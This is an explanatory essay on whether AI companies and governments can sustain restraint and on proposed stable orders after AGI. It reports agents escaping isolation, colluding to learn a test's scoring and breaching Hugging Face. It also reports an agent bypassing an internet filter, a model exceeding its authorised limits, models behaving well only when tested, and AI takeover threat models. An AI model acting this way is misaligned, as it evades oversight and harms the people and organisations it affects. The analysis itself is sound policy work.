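Fehr and Gächter's results support the emphasis on the whole system, since the same students behaved very differently when the rules changed. But the design of individual agents also matters, since Willis and colleagues found substantial differences between models when each played against copies of itself. Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind co-wrote both that study and the paper by Trivedi and colleagues.

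### From small games to rivals with AGI

The stakes in these experiments were small. Fehr and Gächter's students earned about $34 for two hours, Hurlstone's players earned about $20, and nobody's career, country or life was at risk. Larger stakes might make people more careful, but they would also make cheating more profitable. The games lasted ten or twenty rounds, which is too short to show the slow changes in values and membership that a lasting order would have to survive.

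Experiments with AI agents pose an extra difficulty because developers train language models on human writing that includes textbooks and research papers about these games. A model may therefore repeat a well-known solution to the fishery problem without being cooperative in situations it does not recognise. It might also repeat the textbook advice to defect. Trivedi and colleagues also point to evidence that some models behave well when they detect a test and pursue other aims afterwards. In addition, many experiments fill a group with copies of one model. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, used separate teams of GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B and LLaMA-3.3-70B. Copies may anticipate one another more easily than rivals' systems would.

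The comparisons within an experiment are more likely to carry over to AI rivals than the percentages are. Penalties would probably help these rivals cooperate, and uncertainty about the danger would probably make cooperation harder, but there is no reason to expect 82.5% of them to keep an agreement.

Even the comparisons depend on rules that the players could not break. The original GovSim gave every agent the same rights, and *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* changes this by letting one agent seize everything left in the pool. Fehr and Gächter's free riders could keep their tokens but could not use them to take away the other players' power to punish. A country with a decisive lead in AI might be able to take away other countries' power to punish it.

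## How AI companies and governments have behaved so far

AI companies and their governments already face a shared danger while competing for far more money than any experimenter could offer participants. Since 2023 they have made promises, revised some of them, and occasionally stopped work to their own disadvantage.

### What a delay costs

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on data centres and other equipment in 2026, 77% more than the year before (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). That is about $2 billion a day, though some of it pays for ordinary computing. Axios reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, 2026), and Reuters reported that Anthropic's revenue run rate had passed $65 billion (*Anthropic revenue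 run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, 2026). Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and both figures are recent sales scaled up to a year.

Pausing is expensive for a company that is growing fast. Suppose a company has revenue of $70 billion a year, growing at 10% a month. If a pause sets its growth back by one month, then for as long as that growth lasts, its revenue will be about 9% lower than it would have been without the pause. At current revenue, that is a loss of more than $6 billion a year, not counting any customers who move to a rival.

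### A pledge that depended on rivals

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, the company promised to pause training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own safety frameworks within nine months. In April 2025, OpenAI added that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

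In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its 29-month-old unconditional pledge to pause development, citing competitors. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company promised to publish safety plans and risk reports, so outsiders would learn more about the danger even though they could no longer count on Anthropic to pause.

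The usual defence of such a change is that a careful company that stops alone hands the lead to careless ones. This may be true, but every company can believe that the others are the careless ones. The new condition also gives the least protection when the race is close. Suppose two companies adopt it, and each considers six months a significant lead. If one is four months ahead, it continues because its lead is too small, and the other continues because it is behind. Neither stops, even if both think a pause is necessary. A promise to pause whenever the other company pauses would avoid this, but each would need a way to check that the other had stopped.

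### Pauses after accidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

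OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for models the company meant to release. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's own account, adds that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Six days later, OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

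Anthropic also had accidents, disclosing on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. It reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external hacking tests and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after an agent in a training run slipped past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company stopped that run and then paused other work in which its most capable models used tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI set no date for resuming the work and would do so only with additional safeguards. It also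 shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These decisions show that a leading company will give up time and revenue when its own systems misbehave, but not that it would do so for the public's sake alone. A model that acts outside its limits is a defective product, and releasing it could bring lawsuits and drive customers away. OpenAI's September pause also didn't stop its rivals. Within a week, Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, although it restricted access at first.

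### Matching a rival's promise

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to accepting evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who controls the AI company xAI, posted that Amodei was right.

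Altman's reply is the clearest example so far of one AI company's promise leading to another's. It concerned the easiest of the three steps, admitting evaluators. A company can do this and keep developing at full speed, whereas coordinating the pace of development means giving up a possible lead and could break cartel law. Evaluators could still make a later agreement possible by giving each company better evidence of what the others are doing, but only if they can report their findings without a company's permission.

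Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied on 15 September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. This argument relies on every company delaying when it should, but a company bears all the losses from its delay and only part of the harm from releasing too early. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, sounded more worried on 22 November. In an essay quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he wrote that researchers would have to depart from the "default path" if people were to keep control of superintelligence.

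More than 1,100 AI industry employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", a call for restraint. Employees can have a lot of power over an AI company. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all of its staff threatened to leave, and he was back within a week. The staff used their power against a board that was trying to restrain a chief executive, so staff pressure doesn't always favour caution.

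Researchers' leverage may also be temporary. Anthropic estimated that its AI, Claude, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and people still supervised the work. If the trend continues, researchers' threats to resign will matter less each year because companies will need them less.

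### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

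In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping commitments that the White House first obtained in 2023. The average score was about half of the maximum, and the average for protecting models from theft was 17%. These figures may understate compliance, because a company could have scored badly by keeping its security measures secret. An external auditor could help settle such questions if the companies let the auditor publish the findings.

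The accord sets no limit on how fast the companies may develop AI or how capable their systems may become. Trump has repeatedly refused to impose one. On the day of the signing, he vowed never to "stifle" AI. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he also opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), though he added that the technology's "bad elements" needed careful management.

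### Laws that apply to every competitor

A law can remove the disadvantage of being careful, because it imposes the same duty on every company it covers. This may be why OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation on 9 September. Large companies can also gain from regulation if smaller rivals struggle to afford compliance, so their support for it does not prove that they care about the public.

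The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A 3% fine is about 11 days' revenue, or $2.1 billion for a company with annual revenue of $70 billion. That is less than the one-month delay in the earlier example would cost in a year. The Commission's power to have a model withdrawn from the European market is probably the stronger threat.

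EU legislators have also made concessions. In July they postponed a different part of the Act, the rules for high-risk uses of AI such as screening job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. Supporters of the delay wanted to reduce the burden on European business, but the technical standards companies needed were also late.

In the United States, most of the binding rules come from individual states. An Illinois law requires audits, which the White House accord leaves voluntary. New York's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of frontier models, takes effect in January 2027. A state law can influence development far beyond the state because companies seldom want to give up customers there or build a separate model for them. But in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, so some of these laws may not survive.

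Neither Illinois nor the EU can regulate what a Chinese company does in China. If American companies feared Chinese competition enough, they could cite it as a reason to weaken any law that applied only to them.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. In September 2026 the two governments began a new dialogue on AI as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, he and Trump agreed to continue the talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the next round would be in November.

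The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, before that round took place. The Taiwanese report 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave the round's date as 27 November and described the preparations, including work on the agenda and the choice of participants. On 24 November, when the new dialogue had produced one meeting, Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next as forthcoming.

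US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI dialogue with China, expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He said in a speech that the dialogue should also "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (Business Standard, *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry*, 2026). Testing methods are a sensible place to begin because a country can share many of them without slowing its own development.

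The incident channel could be more valuable, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that the governments have not explained who would staff it or what would follow an alert. A government may hesitate to report a serious accident because doing so reveals information about its systems and their weaknesses. It can also report only what it knows. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, but OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, so even a perfect channel between the two governments would have carried no warning for nine days.

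After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed AI should not be allowed to launch major military operations by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. However, VOA notes that no written statement from the Shenzhen talks included the new agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

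Checking compliance with such an agreement would be difficult even if both governments helped, because "human involvement" covers both an officer who studies a machine's recommendation for an hour and one who approves it in three seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine unless the two countries define which decisions must remain in human hands.

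### Competition during the talks

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also covered foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites forecasts by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027 and smuggled chips another 7%. If the United States closed both routes completely and China found no replacement, China would lose almost two fifths of its expected advanced computing power.

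China's commerce ministry said the restrictions violated the two presidents' understandings and warned of countermeasures, but it did not retaliate immediately. On 24 November it extended its suspension of export controls on gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers need for chips and military equipment. A ministry researcher said China was waiting patiently to see what the United States would do. China also wanted to preserve the trade truce, and Xi had political reasons for avoiding a crisis before a party congress in 2027.

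Each government describes safety in a way that suits its position in the race. Bessent considers an American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which would make restricting chips a safety measure. Xi calls for open cooperation and has said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". Open sharing would help China catch up. Both governments may believe what they say, but neither position includes an offer to give up an advantage.

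Because the AI dialogue is part of trade negotiations, each country can withhold something, such as minerals or chips, if the other breaks a promise. But a quarrel over tariffs could also end the AI talks, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

### What caused restraint and whether it spread

The table sorts the main episodes by their most likely cause. Several had more than one.

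| Episode | Main cause | Duration | Did rivals follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's unconditional pause pledge | The company's own policy | 29 months | Partly, with safety frameworks of their own |
| OpenAI's pause in August | Incident | Two weeks, longer for its largest run | No joint pause, but Anthropic stopped some work after its own accidents |
| OpenAI's pause in September | Incident | No end date announced | Google announced a new model within a week |
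| GPT-6.1 Astra and Muse delays | Safety tests and commercial interest | Indefinite for GPT-6.1 Astra | No agreement to delay together |
| Evaluators inside companies | A rival's promise | Began in September 2026 | OpenAI matched Anthropic |
| White House accord | Government pressure and commercial interest | Began in September 2026 | Six companies signed together |
| EU rules for general-purpose AI | Law | No end date | Compulsory for companies selling in the EU |
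| US–China dialogue | Shared risk and a trade truce | Began in September 2026 | Both governments take part |

The restraint that required the largest sacrifices followed incidents, but each company mostly responded to its own incidents. Within days of a rival's promise to let inspectors in, other companies made the same promise, though it did not require anyone to slow down. Laws take longer but cover everyone at once. They are also the only item in the table that a company can't abandon on its own, although it can lobby legislators to change them.

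One reading is that companies have already abandoned the promises that mattered most because of competition. The AI company best known for caution gave up its unconditional pledge because of its rivals. OpenAI stopped work twice, but its competitors continued. The companies kept raising their spending, the EU postponed some of its rules, and the American government restricted Chinese chips in the same week that it discussed shared dangers with China. On this reading, companies and governments accept restraint when they lose little by it or when an accident forces them to.

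The other reading is that coordination usually begins with steps like these. In the ten weeks after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, two rival companies promised to admit evaluators, six companies accepted outside audits, and the two leading powers agreed to warn each other of accidents. None of these commitments limits AI development, but earlier weapons agreements also relied on inspections and exchanges of data. Rivals have good reason to start with such measures when they can't yet see what the others are doing.

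Both readings fit the facts because they concern different kinds of promise. AI companies and governments have begun to coordinate on sharing information, but competition still determines how fast they move. Stronger evidence for the second reading would be a company pausing because of a rival's accident, an evaluator's findings stopping a profitable release, or the US–China dialogue surviving a trade crisis.

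### A short record of a few companies

Even a perfect record over this period would be weak evidence about whether a permanent order would last. Suppose five companies had all kept a safety agreement for three years, giving 15 company-years without a breach. If each company independently had an 18% chance of breaking the agreement each year, there would still be about a 5% chance of this record, but any one company would have only a 2% chance of keeping the agreement for 20 years. Real companies are also not independent, since they react to the same accidents, hire one another's staff and depend on many of the same suppliers.

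The public sees a biased selection of what AI companies and governments do. A company has reason to announce a pause that makes it look responsible and to keep quiet about a risk it decided to take. It may also cancel a dangerous project without telling anyone, since an announcement could lead rivals to try something similar.

The failures are weak evidence too. Anthropic withdrew its pledge when it could not reliably check what its competitors were doing and had no treaty to protect it from them. Better verification or a frightening accident could make restraint easier. AGI could make restraint harder by taking away the influence of employees and customers, or by giving one company or country a lead that others could no longer challenge.

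Much of the present cooperation depends on particular people. Trump, whose term ends in January 2029, told Xi in Shenzhen that their countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

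## Proposed stable arrangements and expert forecasts

An order meant to last for generations after AGI can't depend on the goodwill of particular leaders. Researchers have sketched five arrangements that might last without a world government. People could live as owners in a machine economy, states could keep one another in check, territories could become too costly to conquer, far more capable AIs could look after people, or societies could limit the technology or spread it widely. The important questions about each are what would hold it together, what someone could gain by breaking it, which shock could end it, and how well people would live under it.

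### People as owners

In a market order, AI systems do nearly all the work and people live on what they own. This order depends on property law, but owners who contribute no work rely on others to respect their property rights. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose strengthening this order by letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as corporations already can.

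Salib and Goldstein consider AIs whose goals differ from people's. Today people can shut down or retrain such a system at will, and it owns nothing it earns. It therefore has little to lose by attacking, and people who expect an attack have reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides attack, although both would prefer peace. They think a ban on needlessly harming AIs, similar to laws against cruelty to animals, would have little effect. They think trade would do more to prevent conflict, because each side would lose future income by attacking the other.

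Suppose an AI gains 4 units of value a year from trading with people, and gives each year 0.9 times the weight of the year before. Peace is then worth 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 to it. If it could seize property worth 30 by attacking, it stays at peace. But if human work loses most of its value and trade brings only 1 a year, peace is worth 10, which is less than the 30 it would gain by attacking.

AGI makes the second result more likely. People would still have something to sell, because even a partner who is better at everything has limited time and gains by leaving some tasks to others. Economists call this comparative advantage, but it doesn't guarantee large gains. If an AI gains $5 a day from a person's work and could earn $50 a day from the land and energy that support that person, trade gives the person little protection.

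People might instead be protected by the property laws that AIs would need to deal peacefully with one another, as Hanson argued in a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*. An AI that helped rob humans would have reason to worry that the others might rob it next. The historical evidence for this argument is mixed. Governments have often seized the property of one group, such as Indigenous peoples in North America or Jews in Nazi Germany, while continuing to protect the property of others. Humans and AIs are easy to tell apart, so AIs could take from people without alarming one another much.

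AIs with property could also save, and people would own a shrinking share of the world if they reinvested less than the AIs did. The shock most likely to end this order is a change in the law, made by a government or by AIs when human owners can no longer gain leverage by withholding their labour.

Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption supports a more hopeful version, in which the machines are loyal. In his 2019 essay, people's AIs gather resources for them and keep them safe while those people work out what they want. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* lists a talk by Christiano, "A typical, reasonably-good future", in the programme for May 2026, but gives only the title. That isn't enough to show whether he still has this kind of order in mind, or that he expects things to go well. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers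 2026) quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

Owners would also have to supervise machines that understood their affairs better than they did. Shareholders have a milder form of this problem with company managers. At the July 2025 workshop, the legal scholar Kirthana Singh Khurana compared the difficulty of making corporations serve the public good with that of aligning AI. According to *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, a listener suggested studying how corporations drift from their shareholders' interests and which remedies people have tried.

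### Two balances of power

States with AGI could remain independent and accept limits on weapons or computing power that inspectors could verify. This arrangement would depend on the threat of retaliation. A state that cheated could build a lead before the others noticed, and a breakthrough that made retaliation impossible would end the arrangement.

Such a balance would restrain states abroad but not at home, so citizens would need some power of their own. Acemoglu and Robinson describe the conditions for liberty as a "narrow corridor" in their 2019 book of that name. In their model, state and society each invest in strength, and both must have a reason to keep investing. Suppose the state has a strength of 10 and society has 9. Two more units would put society ahead, so citizens have reason to organise, and the state has to improve to keep up. If AGI raises the state's strength to 100,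 two more units would still leave society far behind, so citizens give up and the state no longer needs to earn their cooperation.

One of their historical examples is ancient Athens, where citizens could vote to exile a politician who had become too powerful. A comparable safeguard after AGI might require several independent bodies to approve any large use of automated police. It would work only if the police obeyed that rule even when a president ordered them to break it.

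Citizens would also need tools that help them more than they help the government. Fazl Barez of Oxford spoke at the July 2025 workshop about which AI capabilities empower states and which empower citizens. Automated surveillance mainly helps states. Private AI advisers and software that audits public spending could help citizens, provided the government doesn't control the computers they run on.

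A balance of power within states could help maintain one between them. Suppose foreign inspectors have a 50% chance of finding a secret AI project, and each of five employees who know about it has an independent 20% chance of exposing it. The chance that the project is discovered is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8⁵, or about 84%. A government may therefore trust a rival more if the rival has free newspapers and courts that protect whistleblowers. This advantage would shrink if AI systems replaced the employees.

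Rivalry between states can also weaken citizens' power over their own governments. Governments often cite foreign threats to justify more secrecy or fewer checks on their power, and a state whose parliament must approve each military action may respond to an attack more slowly. For the balance between states and the balance between government and citizens to both last, the delay caused by domestic checks would have to be shorter than the rival's likely lead.

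### Territories too costly to conquer

A strong defensive advantage would protect communities without requiring anyone to keep a promise. Suppose an attacker must spend *k* times as much as the defender to take a territory. A community with a share *s* of the world's resources can hold out against everyone else combined if

*s* × *k* > 1 − *s*, or *s* > 1/(1 + *k*)

If *k* is 100, the community needs about 1% of all resources when it spends everything it has on defence, and about 9% when it spends only a tenth. A new weapon that cut *k* from 100 to 5 would raise these thresholds to 17% and 67%. An inventor would therefore gain a great deal from finding such a weapon, and its discovery would end this order.

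Nuclear weapons already make the countries that have them hard to conquer, but neighbours on Earth still share an atmosphere and can spread diseases to one another. Some people hope that distance would provide better protection in space, but the political scientist Daniel Deudney argued in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expansion into space would make catastrophe more likely, partly because anyone who could steer asteroids away from a planet could also steer them towards it. The philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2018 that distant colonies would develop into very different kinds of beings and would be too far apart to share a government, and that fear of one another's weapons could lead them to strike first.

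The argument that defenders have the advantage is strongest when the attacker's aim is conquest. A fleet from a star ten light-years away would take more than ten years to arrive and would have to carry everything it needed. It would also have to slow down before it could capture anything, which would make it easier to see and hit. The defenders could use the energy of their own star, and they could leave the attackers little reward by destroying whatever they were about to lose.

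Destroying a settlement takes much less effort. A 1,000-tonne object moving at 90% of the speed of light has the energy of about 28 million megatons of TNT, thousands of times the yield of all today's nuclear weapons. A Sun-like star gives off that much energy in less than a thousandth of a second. If the object were launched from ten light-years away, light from the launch would arrive only about 13 months before it. At 99% of light speed, the warning would be about five weeks.

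A small artificial habitat might be able to dodge an object launched at it, which a planet could not do. If the habitat changed its speed by one metre per second a year before the expected impact, it would be more than 30,000 kilometres from where it would otherwise have been. To hit it, the attacker would need an object that could steer, or many objects. Settlements that scattered and moved unpredictably could also survive an attack and retaliate.

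Who is right about space therefore depends partly on what attackers want. A power-maximising agent that wants a star's resources must capture them intact, which distance makes difficult, but a frightened neighbour may be content to destroy them. Distance also gives less protection against messages, which travel at the speed of light and could carry propaganda or malicious software, although a settlement could refuse to listen.

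Even a strong defensive advantage would not ensure that a community treated its own members well. It would protect a tyranny as well as a democracy, and outsiders could not rescue the tyranny's victims.

### Care by more capable AIs

Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, gave the July 2025 workshop's other keynote, "Flourishing in a highly unequal world". He argued that future beings will differ greatly in power and intelligence, so people should aim for "healthy asymmetric" relations like those between parent and child. Under this arrangement, people would be safe because the AIs wanted them to be.

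The comparison shows that a powerful being can care reliably for a weaker one who has little to offer in return, but parents do so because evolution favored it. According to Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping relatives can spread if *r* × *B* is greater than *C*, where *r* measures how closely the two are related, *B* is the relative's reproductive gain, and *C* is the helper's reproductive loss. For a parent and child, *r* is one half, so a gene for parental sacrifice can spread if the child gains more than twice what the parent loses. AIs have no genetic relation to people, so their care would have to come from training and survive every later change to their design.

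Most children also grow up, and neighbours or courts can intervene if their parents mistreat them. People might depend on AIs forever, with no higher authority to appeal to. An AI that stopped caring about people would save whatever it spent on them. In a very large economy, that spending would be a small fraction of its income, so even fairly weak care could be enough while competition among AIs was mild. Harsh competition, or an error that later AIs inherited, could end that care.

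Jacob Steinhardt, who heads the AI research organisation Transluce, suggested encouraging such care by flooding the internet with high-quality examples of AIs acting on good values, so that later models would learn from them. Sydney's erratic personality spread through training data, which suggests that models pick up such patterns. But a model can learn to describe good behaviour without becoming committed to it.

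David Dalrymple, also known as davidad, until recently directed the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The schedule for the May 2026 workshop listed his talk "The Flourishing Coalition", and he described such a coalition in *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview with The Cognitive Revolution. He expects rogue AIs to appear, but also many well-aligned ones, which could use mathematical proofs to establish trust and defend themselves together. He said that "every good AI is good in the same way", while rogues differ from one another. If he is right, rogues would find it harder to unite.

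The coalition would pay dividends to attract members and produce things everyone could use, such as operating systems with mathematical proofs of their security. Power would ideally rest with a council of 5 to 31 centres that ran different models and drew on different cultures. Having more centres makes the council safer only if they fail independently. If each then has a 10% chance of going bad, the chance that a majority does is about 0.9% with five centres and less than one in 100 million with 31. If all the centres learned from the same flawed data, the chance of a majority going bad could be 10% however many there were.

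Dalrymple thinks that models trained on human writing start out slightly good, and that the right further training makes them better. He also thinks the market favours alignment, because misaligned products don't sell. His estimate of the chance of doom has fallen from more than 70% in 2022 to less than 5%.

However, buyers can reward only the behaviour they see, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a leading company. The interviewer also raised tests in which Andon Labs had AI models run simulated businesses and found Anthropic's Claude "ruthless". Dalrymple blamed a training method that leads Claude to treat tests as games in which breaking rules is acceptable. Other researchers cannot easily check his more general impression that recent models have become wise. He called his evidence "so empirical, as opposed to rigorous, that I can't even transfer the evidence".

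Dalrymple named five ways his hopes could fail. He could be wrong about the models' wisdom. Somebody could use AI to make a catastrophic biological weapon. A country might launch a first strike with an untested wonder weapon. Two strong but violent coalitions might go to war. Finally, solar farms might outbid farmers for the land that feeds people, which would be an example of absolute disempowerment. He expects computing to move to space by the late 2030s, which would relieve the pressure on land if it happened soon enough.

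He also considers the gradual disempowerment of biological humans "one hundred percent inevitable", though not necessarily bad. He would be among the first to upload his own mind. People who uploaded might keep some influence, but they would enter the competition among digital minds that worries Bostrom.

### Tools and dispersed technology

The proposals so far accept that AGI will exist and try to make it safe to live with. At the July 2025 workshop, Beatrice Erkers of Existential Hope, a project that develops positive visions of the future, presented two near-future scenarios that would instead change the technology. In the tool-AI scenario, countries coordinate to limit agentic AGI, meaning general systems that pursue goals on their own. In the "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, scenario, many independent groups develop technology, prioritizing inventions that protect people.

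An agreement to build only tools would need a boundary that inspectors could check. *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes caps of 10^27 operations for training a system and 10^20 operations a second for running it. Controlling the chip supply would help enforce these caps.

A defector could gain a great deal by building agents. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents do better than tools because they can choose which actions to take and which data to learn from. Agents also save time by not waiting for human approval. An agent that takes one second per step would finish a 1,000-step task in about 17 minutes, but the task would take more than eight and a half hours if a person spent 30 seconds approving each step. Companies already sell agents, so this order would have to reverse a profitable practice.

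Dalrymple's earlier work offers a partial substitute. His programme treats unsafe AI "kind of like uranium", to be kept in a containment vessel. The AI inside designs a piece of software or a small, specialised neural network and proves that the design meets certain conditions, and people release only designs that pass. He estimates that this method could eventually do work worth 5% to 12% of GDP, but people might still want unrestricted AI for the remaining work, which makes up at least 88% of the economy.

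He no longer thinks an agreement for everyone to slow down is realistic, because China is determined to end its dependence on foreign chip-making equipment. He still thinks agreements against misuse are practical. For example, countries could agree to keep their most capable models behind filters that block dangerous requests, instead of letting anybody download them.

The d/acc scenario needs less agreement. The programmer Vitalik Buterin, who introduced the term in 2023, favours technologies such as those for cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines and more secure software, which protect people whether or not their rivals cooperate. Spreading technology widely also makes it harder for one company or government to seize control.

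It also puts dangerous tools in more hands. Suppose 1,000 groups can each make a catastrophic weapon, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of trying to use one in a given year. The chance of at least one attempt is 63% a year. Defences that stopped 99% of attempts would lower the yearly chance of a disaster to 1%, but the chance of at least one disaster over 50 years would still be about 39%. The main danger to this order is a weapon that remains cheaper to use than to stop. Stephen Casper, of MIT and the UK's AI Security Institute, spoke at the same workshop about very capable models that anyone can download and how to reduce the danger once they have spread. Dalrymple's agreements against misuse would prevent some of that spread, but they would also work against d/acc's aim of dispersing power.

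### Which standards the orders would meet

The table gives rough judgements and assumes that each order works as intended.

| Order | Survival | Material comfort | Political influence | Human values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People as owners | Yes, while others respect their property | Good for owners, poor for people who own nothing | Mostly for the rich | As far as owners spend money on them |
| Balanced states and societies | Likely, unless deterrence fails | Affordable if governments provide it | Yes, where citizens can keep up with the state | Yes, after the bill for defence |
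| Defensive advantage | Likely in each protected territory | Varies | Varies | Secure, but so are cruel values |
| Care by AIs | Yes, while the care lasts | Probably very good | Little | Depends on how well AIs understand them |
| Tools and dispersed technology | Likely, apart from misuse | Good, with slower growth | Yes, while people's work is needed | Yes |

People would keep political influence most securely in a world that used AI only as a tool, because employers and governments would still need them. That arrangement also offers one of the largest rewards for defecting, since an actor that built AGI could outgrow the rest. An arrangement in which AIs cared for people might tempt defectors less as long as that care took few resources, but people would have no way to enforce it.

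The orders could also follow or support one another. Countries might limit AI to tools until they had better defences, or AIs that cared about people might also respect people's property. A combination would be safer only if its parts didn't share a weakness. For example, property law and a caring AI would both fail if competition were so harsh that every AI that left resources to humans lost out.

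### What surveys of experts have found

Surveys have asked experts how good or bad the effects of advanced AI will be, but have not asked them to choose between these orders. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the results of its 2023 survey. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

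Three other studies drew on different groups. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* covers a poll by the news site Cybernews. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts rated risks anonymously over three rounds and could revise their answers after seeing their colleagues' reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in 2022 for experts and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting events. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* cites the tournament's estimate of extinction risk.

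| Survey | Who answered | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Are good or bad outcomes of superhuman AI more likely? | 68% thought good outcomes were more likely |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,489 AI researchers | How likely is AI to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment? | Median 10%, mean 18%; a quarter answered 25% or more |
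| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 researchers | What will be AI's long-run effect on humanity? | 48.5% good, 19.4% somewhat negative, 9.7% extremely negative |
| Delphi study, late 2025 | 272 experts from 37 countries | How likely is each of 24 risks to cause a catastrophe by 2030? | More than 10% for 18 of the risks |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | 80 experts and 89 superforecasters | How likely is AI to cause human extinction by 2100? | Median 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters |

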